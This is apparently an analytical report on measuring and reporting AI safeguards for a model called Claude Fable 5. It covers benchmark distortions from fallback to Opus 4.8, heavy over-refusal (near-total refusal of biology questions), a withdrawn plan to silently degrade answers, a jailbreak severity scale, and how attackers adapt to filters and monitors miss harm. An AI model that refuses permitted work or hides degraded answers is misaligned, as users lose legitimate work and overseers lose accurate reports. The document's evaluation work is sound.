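Outside evaluators had to decide whose answers they were scoring. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several of them. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered whatever Fable's filter had flagged. Through the interface for developers, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable both ways:

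| Treatment of flagged questions | Vals Index (overall) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 75.14% | 93.18% |
| Each refusal counts as a failure | 74.92% | 55.56% |

Fable's 38-point drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, moved it from second place to 94th. The drop also implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. The overall index hardly changed, so a reader who looked only at the index would conclude that refusals barely affected performance.

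Both GPQA scores are correct, but they apply to different users. The higher one is the accuracy a customer gets with the fallback, and the lower one is what a developer gets without it. Neither measures the underlying model's accuracy on science questions, which would require testing Mythos. To find how much Fable contributes when the fallback is on, an evaluator would also need to run Opus 4.8 alone on all the questions. If Opus scored 92%, for example, Fable would add about one percentage point on questions of this kind.

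The lower score also doesn't measure over-refusal, because it counts both incorrect answers and refusals as failures, and the policy may be meant to block some advanced science questions. The number of refusals would be more useful. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, which fits a policy of blocking most of the field better than occasional mistaken refusals.

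Other evaluators found smaller but still substantial effects. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included the Opus answers in Fable's score. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the combined system passed 17.6% of those on which Opus took over. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching models.

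The published figures for that test are also not fully consistent. Its evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but the overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that Opus took over on only about 15%, if that rate is a simple average over all tasks. The evaluators may have counted refusals differently for the two figures.

Claude Code recorded switches between models in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A chart in the article shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild software from its compiled form. Any "Fable" score from such a run would partly or wholly reflect Opus's work.

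The safeguards also prevented some measurements. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the questions for its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the prompts for 30 days. Customers who rely on independent tests are among those affected, but refusal rates don't measure this effect.

### Earlier release or narrower filters

Anthropic defends the wide margin using a different baseline. In its August announcement, it argues that the alternative was to delay Fable for weeks or months, rather than to release it with an excellent biology filter. Under that comparison, programmers and lawyers gained a better model, and biologists lost little because Opus 4.8 answered their questions, as it would have if Fable had not been released.

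The dates roughly support the estimated delay. The better biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable was offline for nearly three weeks of that time, so the wide margin gave users about 40 days of access they would otherwise have missed. Without the launch, the better filter might have taken even longer to arrive, if Anthropic used live traffic to find mistakes in the filtering.

This is a good argument for launching with a wide margin, but it weakens with time, because an early release doesn't justify keeping a temporary restriction for a year. The argument also depends on a wide filter and a delay being the only options. Anthropic could have offered Fable to vetted biologists sooner, or accepted a somewhat narrower margin. Whether a narrower margin would have been safe depends on how many more harmful requests it would have let through, and the company published no estimate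 of that.

The comparison with a later release doesn't address some of the objections users had. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, but no longer did a day later. People who bought access to Fable couldn't reliably predict which questions it would answer. Developers whose programs received refusals instead of fallbacks would have been better off staying with Opus.

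How strong either side's case is depends on the harm involved. Anthropic says Fable could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. If so, downgrading many thousands of homework questions may be justified to stop one such person. Rerouting routine debugging is harder to justify when the aim is to stop a technique that, by the company's own account, revealed nothing other models couldn't find.

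### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Users could not have checked how often one of Fable's original safeguards was triggered. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's launch documents said that the company would subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, and would not notify users. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and critics worried that it would prevent academics from testing the model properly.

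Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. It would now send these requests openly to Opus 4.8, as it already did with the others. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

Secrecy has a security benefit. An attacker who sees a fallback learns that the request triggered the filter and can try different wording, but may not notice a slightly worse answer. A legitimate researcher may not notice it either, and may publish a benchmark score based on it or abandon a sound idea because of it.

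Hidden degradation also goes undetected by most of the measurements used to judge a safeguard, because it produces no refusal to count and no label showing that another model answered. An outside tester would see only lower performance, which could equally come from a weakness in the model. Detecting it would take a matched comparison with a version that lacked the safeguard, and very few people had access to Mythos.

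Making a safeguard visible can raise the number of reported false positives even if the classifier makes no more mistakes than before, because users had no way to complain about mistakes that were hidden from them. A rise in complaints after such a change is therefore weak evidence that the filter got worse.

### A severity score with a moving baseline

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone should act on it. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with several other companies. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

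Assessors score a jailbreak on four things: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The total determines the level. Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other three scores.

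The draft illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would receive a high score for its advantage over existing tools. The same output from the same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every security scanner now detects the vulnerability and the baseline is therefore higher.

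This rule applies the marginal-risk approach to single incidents. Its advantage is that it stops a company or government from treating a jailbreak as an emergency when anyone could get the same result from a free tool. Under this rule, the Amazon finding would probably have been level 0, given Anthropic's tests of other models.

That conclusion also suits Anthropic, which proposed the scale shortly after the finding led to its model being taken offline. The result depends on which tools the assessors try and how much help they give each one. A weaker model may easily find a vulnerability once someone points it to the right file, even if it would never have found it by searching the whole program. A fair test gives every model the same starting information that the jailbroken model had.

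A moving baseline can make a company's record appear to improve even if its filters haven't changed. As other models improve, new jailbreaks score lower, so the number of severe ones may fall even if attackers get past the filter just as often. Tse and colleagues' warning about small increases in risk also applies here. If each company measures its jailbreaks against the others' latest models, every company can score low while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

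The same baseline also affects Fable's false positive rate. Anthropic aims to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and treats the rest as low-risk. When a competitor releases a stronger model, some requests that Anthropic aimed to block become low-risk under this policy. If the filter still blocks them, its false positive rate rises, even though neither the filter nor the requests have changed.

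## What an honest report should contain

Anthropic's published figures for Claude Fable 5 were often hard to interpret because the company gave a reduction without a starting rate, or a trigger rate without the share of triggers that were mistakes. A standard list of what to report would make such gaps easier to spot. Several organisations have written guidance that could supply parts of the list, but most of it concerns how dangerous a model is rather than how much protection a safeguard adds or how much it burdens users.

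### What existing guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, published in February 2025, set out five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to collect or check the evidence. In the institute's summary, none of the steps requires testing the system without the safeguards or counting the benign requests it refuses, so a system that refused everything could pass.

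NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). Comments closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The voluntary guidance covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results, but it is not a guide to comparing safeguards or measuring their effects on users. A newer draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift studies use existing tools as the baseline, so this draft may help evaluators show what an attacker could do without the model.

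In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document that explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests. It also leaves out tests of agents.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), developed with advice from 23 experts, is the most detailed reporting standard. Version 1 covers benchmark tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons. Its checklist of items to report includes the number of test questions, the grading method, the uncertainty in the results, the safeguards active during the test, and results under alternative conditions, which could include a run without the safeguards. But the "baseline" in STREAM is normally the score of human experts on the same questions, which helps readers judge how capable a model is but not how well its safeguards work. The checklist has no item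 for over-refusal, delay or cost.

The baseline in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is a system's response to plain harmful prompts, which testers compare with its response to the same prompts disguised by a jailbreak. The difference measures how much the jailbreak weakens the system, but not how much the safeguards add, because they are active in both tests.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to covering both harm and cost. It recommends that companies report false positive rates on benign prompts, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs once they have. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers the model, because safeguards may differ between platforms. The recommendations cover only biology, and GovAI's summary doesn't mention cheap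 alternatives, delay or the cost of human review.

Medical researchers have had specific guidance on reporting harms since 2004, when the CONSORT group added a harms extension to its guidelines for clinical trials. The group updated the extension in 2022, and its main checklist, revised in 2025, also covers harms. Under the extension, researchers should explain how they defined and assessed harms, and report the harms in every group, including the untreated group. They should also report how many participants stopped treatment because of harms. The equivalents for a safeguard would be the refusal rate of the undefended model and the number of users who stopped using the product.

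McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM, but the comparison with medicine has limits. A patient who risks a drug's side effects usually also stands to benefit from it, whereas a filter mostly protects people other than the users it wrongly blocks. An average over everyone affected can therefore hide the harm to those users.

The law does not fill these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither appears to require developers to report a false positive rate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly build companies' own frameworks into their reporting requirements. A company that never promised to measure over-refusal may therefore have no legal duty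 to report it.

### A proposed report

A developer could describe a safeguard in ten steps.

1. State the claim and the threat, including the attackers' skill and the time they have, because a filter that stops amateurs may not stop experts. Say in advance what result would show that the safeguard had failed, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards.

2. Test the current model without the safeguard to isolate the safeguard's effect, the previous version of the product to show customers what an upgrade changes, and a cheap alternative, such as a one-line safety prompt, to show whether the extra expense was worthwhile.

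3. Give the operating point, because a detector can miss less by wrongly flagging more. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends comparing detectors at fixed, low false positive rates. Also state how many versions of the safeguard and of each alternative the developer tried, because the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is.

4. Report how many harmful requests succeeded in each condition, out of how many, with 95% intervals, so that readers can judge whether a difference could be chance. Keep fixed lists of attacks separate from adaptive tests, and give the number of attempts allowed, because more attempts produce more successes.

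5. Split the blocks by source, and say how many requests the model would have refused anyway, because otherwise the safeguard gets credit for the model's own training.

6. Measure false positives on a random sample of ordinary traffic, which reflects what the average user experiences, and on borderline benign requests, which reflect what specialists experience. Include benign requests written in the style of known jailbreaks, because, as MLCommons warns, a developer can make a system resist a jailbreak by training it to reject anything in that style.

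7. Break down the costs by user group, because a low average can hide a product that is useless to some people. In biology, the groups could follow examples in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which range from a school pupil learning about gene editing to scientists designing therapies.

8. Report accuracy on legitimate tasks, delay, computing cost and hours of human review, because a count of refusals misses all of them.

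9. Report how many users appealed against a block, how many appeals succeeded and how long they took, because a wrong block that lasts a week costs more than one that lasts a minute. A low number of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, since many users will simply rephrase the request or leave.

10. List every change to the model, threshold or policy since the tests, because any of them can alter the error rates.

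For the intervals in the fourth step, a more advanced method can be worthwhile when many models answer the same questions. In AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method can separate differences between questions from differences between AI models, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For a single safeguard tested on a few hundred prompts, a simple interval and a count of the prompts whose outcome changed will usually be enough.

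### What changes for monitors and agents

Wrong blocks are the main cost of a filter, because it acts without asking anyone. A monitor's cost and benefit both depend on its reviewers. If a monitor catches a share s of harmful activity, reviewers reach a share t of those alerts before the damage occurs, and they recognise a share u of what they reach, then

share of harm stopped = s × t × u.

If a monitor flags 90% of harmful activity, but reviewers reach only 60% of those alerts in time and recognise 80% of the ones they reach as harmful, only 43% of the harmful activity is stopped. Reporting the 90% alone would make the benefit look more than twice as large as it is.

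The developer needs to report the number of alerts per reviewer and the time from the event to a response. Suppose a monitor raises 300 alerts a day and three reviewers can each read 80 a day. The backlog grows by 60 alerts a day, and after 20 working days it contains 1,200, or five days' work for the whole team. An average response time from the first week would be much shorter than one from the fourth.

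Missed cases are harder to count because they trigger no alert. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity finds very few of them when harm is rare. The company can instead plant harmful test cases in the live system without telling the reviewers, then count how many the monitor misses and how many the reviewers wrongly dismiss. The planted cases have to resemble real misuse, or the result will be too favourable.

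The main drawback of an agent guardrail is that the agent completes fewer tasks. An average over all tasks can hide a larger drop on long ones. For example, a guardrail might lower completion from 90% to 89% on short tasks and from 70% to 63% on long ones. With equal numbers of each, the average falls by four points, but a customer who uses the agent for long tasks loses seven. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends plotting task success and rule violations against task length. It also suggests plotting risk against task success.

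Agents also need repeated runs, since the same agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to the researchers' own findings on how reliable agents are.

### One filter, reported twice

The invented filter that catches 95% of harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, shows how much the choice of figures matters. Its developer could truthfully publish this summary:

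> Our new filter stops 95% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.5% of legitimate ones. Harmful answers are down 97.5%. In testing, 95% of the filter's blocks were correct.

A full report on the same filter might look like this. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim and threat | Stop amateurs who use public jailbreaks from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons |
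| Operating point and tuning | Threshold set on separate data for 0.5% false positives; best of 12 filters and best of 12 safety prompts |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, of 1,000 | Previous model, no filter: 400 (37–43%) |
| | Current model, no filter: 40 (3.0–5.4%) |
| | Current model, safety prompt only: 20 (1.3–3.1%) |
| | Current model, filter: 10 (0.5–1.8%) |
| Adaptive test: successes on 50 harmful requests, up to 20 attempts each | No filter: 31 (48–74%); filter: 12 (14–37%); safety prompt: not tested |
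| Blocks by source, harmful requests | Filter: 950, of which the model would have refused 920; model: 40 of the 50 that the filter passed |
| Added refusals, 10,000 ordinary benign requests | Filter: 50 (0.4–0.7%); safety prompt: 10 (0.05–0.2%) |
| Added refusals, 1,000 benign security requests | Filter: 60 (4.7–7.7%); safety prompt: not tested |
| Live traffic, one day | 5,095 blocks in 1,000,000 requests; 9 of 500 sampled blocks correct |
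| Sessions with a wrong block | Security staff: 45%; other users: 3% |
| Legitimate tasks solved, of 500 | No filter: 410; filter: 408 |
| Delay and computing | Median 0.04 seconds, slowest 1% over 0.9 seconds; 3% more computing |
| Human review | 17 hours a month, for a sample of 500 blocks |
| Appeals | 120 a day, of which 114 succeed; median wait two days |
| Changes since testing | Model updated two weeks later; only the test on harmful requests repeated |

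Every number in the short summary is correct. The 97.5% drop is measured against the previous model, and most of it came from better safety training. The drop is 75% when measured against the current model without the filter. Only 30 of the filter's 950 correct blocks stopped a request that the model would have answered. The claim that 95% of blocks were correct comes from a test with one harmful request for every ten ordinary ones, and fewer than 2% of blocks are correct on live traffic.

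The short summary also omits the best evidence for the filter. When attackers could adapt, the filter cut their success rate from 62% to 24%, a much larger drop in percentage points than on the fixed list. A developer who reported only the most flattering percentages would leave out the result most useful to a customer worried about skilled attackers.

Some entries in the full report have no results. The developer did not run the adaptive test on the safety prompt, so readers can't tell whether the prompt would also have stopped those attackers. The developer also did not repeat the test on security requests after updating the model. Writing "not tested" in these entries takes no extra work and stops readers from assuming that the missing results were good.

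### Keeping details from attackers

A full report could help attackers if it listed the subjects in which the filter misses most often or described a jailbreak that still works. That is a good reason to withhold those details, but not the rest of the report. Knowing that a filter adds 0.04 seconds of delay or wrongly blocks 6% of security questions doesn't help anyone get past it. A low false positive rate on one subject may suggest that the filter blocks less readily there, but an attacker could learn as much by sending a few requests.

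MLCommons publishes how systems perform but keeps its exact attack prompts, templates and code secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. The statement could confirm, for example, that the developer tested the undefended model on the same prompts, without revealing them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* goes further, arguing that government institutes should be able to test the models themselves before companies apply safeguards. Outside checks matter because secrecy also protects companies with poor results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that companies' methods and results on biological risk are often very opaque, and doubts that the need to withhold dangerous information fully explains this.

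When the danger is temporary, delaying publication is better than permanent secrecy. A company could immediately publish the number of serious jailbreaks it knows about, then describe each one after fixing it, or after a fixed period if it has no fix. Software companies already handle security flaws similarly, and in September 2025 UK AISI published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting that practice to AI safeguards. The company should set the publication date before it has the results so that it can't delay only the bad ones.

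Aggregation helps when a detailed breakdown would reveal a weak spot. For example, a company could report one miss rate for all weapons-related requests instead of a rate for each type of weapon. It needs to keep the same groups in every report, because otherwise it could hide a deterioration by merging a bad category with a good one. False positives need less aggregation than misses, and readers need the detail more, since a vaccine researcher can't learn much from an average that includes unrelated uses such as poetry.

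### A minimum version for small teams

Many research groups can't afford a thorough adaptive test and have no live traffic or appeals to report, but they can still run the most important comparisons. A team could collect 300 harmful requests, 300 ordinary benign ones and 300 borderline benign ones, then send all 900 to the model three times, first with no safeguard, then with a one-line safety prompt, and then with the new safeguard. At one cent each, the 2,700 responses would cost $27, though checking them would take longer than generating them.

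The minimum report would contain the nine resulting counts, the threshold, the number of versions tried, the number of prompts whose outcome changed, and a list of what the team didn't test. The team should also publish the prompts where it is safe. Beyer and colleagues suggest that creators of large data sets define a small standard subset, so that groups with little computing power at least test on the same prompts.

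A team that tests 300 prompts of each kind and finds no wrong blocks can report that it found none, but it can't claim that the rate of wrong blocks is negligible. On harmful requests, an attack success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of almost six percentage points. The test could detect that a safeguard halves attack success or refuses a third of borderline requests, but not a difference of one or two percentage points between two good filters.

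This excuse doesn't apply to a company with millions of users, which already has the traffic needed to measure false positives. Reviewing a sample of 500 blocks at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. Readers can reasonably ask why such a company would publish only the minimum version.

### Comparing harm with inconvenience

A report can give a safeguard's break-even ratio, which is the number of wrong blocks it adds divided by the number of harmful answers it prevents. The safeguard is worth having only if one harmful answer is at least that many times as bad as one wrong block. The report can't prove that this is true, because no unit measures both a harmful answer and a wrongly blocked homework question.

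On a day with 100 harmful requests among a million, if harmful requests succeed as often as in the fixed test, the invented filter and the safety prompt compare like this:

| Comparison | Harmful answers prevented | Wrong refusals added | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt instead of nothing | 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Filter instead of nothing | 3 | 5,000 | About 1,700 |
| Filter instead of safety prompt | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

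Suppose a customer considers a harmful answer 2,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For this customer, the filter is better than no safeguard, but the safety prompt is better than the filter. If a report compared the filter only with the undefended model, the customer would wrongly choose the filter. The filter would be the right choice for a customer who considered a harmful answer 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

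These ratios depend on the kind of attacker. If all 100 harmful requests came from people as persistent as those in the adaptive test, the filter would prevent about 38 harmful answers a day, and its break-even ratio would fall to about 130. The ratio also treats all harmful answers as equally bad, so it is most useful within a single category, such as malware or biological weapons.

Some researchers try to estimate the harm itself. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe how a developer could measure the effort needed to get past its safeguards and enter that figure in a model of how much the AI system would help attackers. The resulting risk estimate is closer to what decision-makers need than an attack success rate. But it depends on assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how easily they would give up,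 and the test can't check those assumptions. The developer should therefore publish the original counts alongside the estimate.

On the cost side, Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes rating requests about hacking by how much they would help an attacker, how much they would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make them. The ratings rely on expert judgement, but publishing them would let security professionals dispute individual ratings rather than just complain that the filter is too strict.

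GovAI suggests combining results into "safeguard levels" that show whether a product's protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. Levels would be easier for a customer or regulator to use than a table with 17 rows, but they would also depend on someone's decision about how many wrong blocks are acceptable. A company or standards body that publishes a level should also publish the weights behind it and the separate results for harm and cost, so that a hospital and a games company can reach different conclusions from the same tests.
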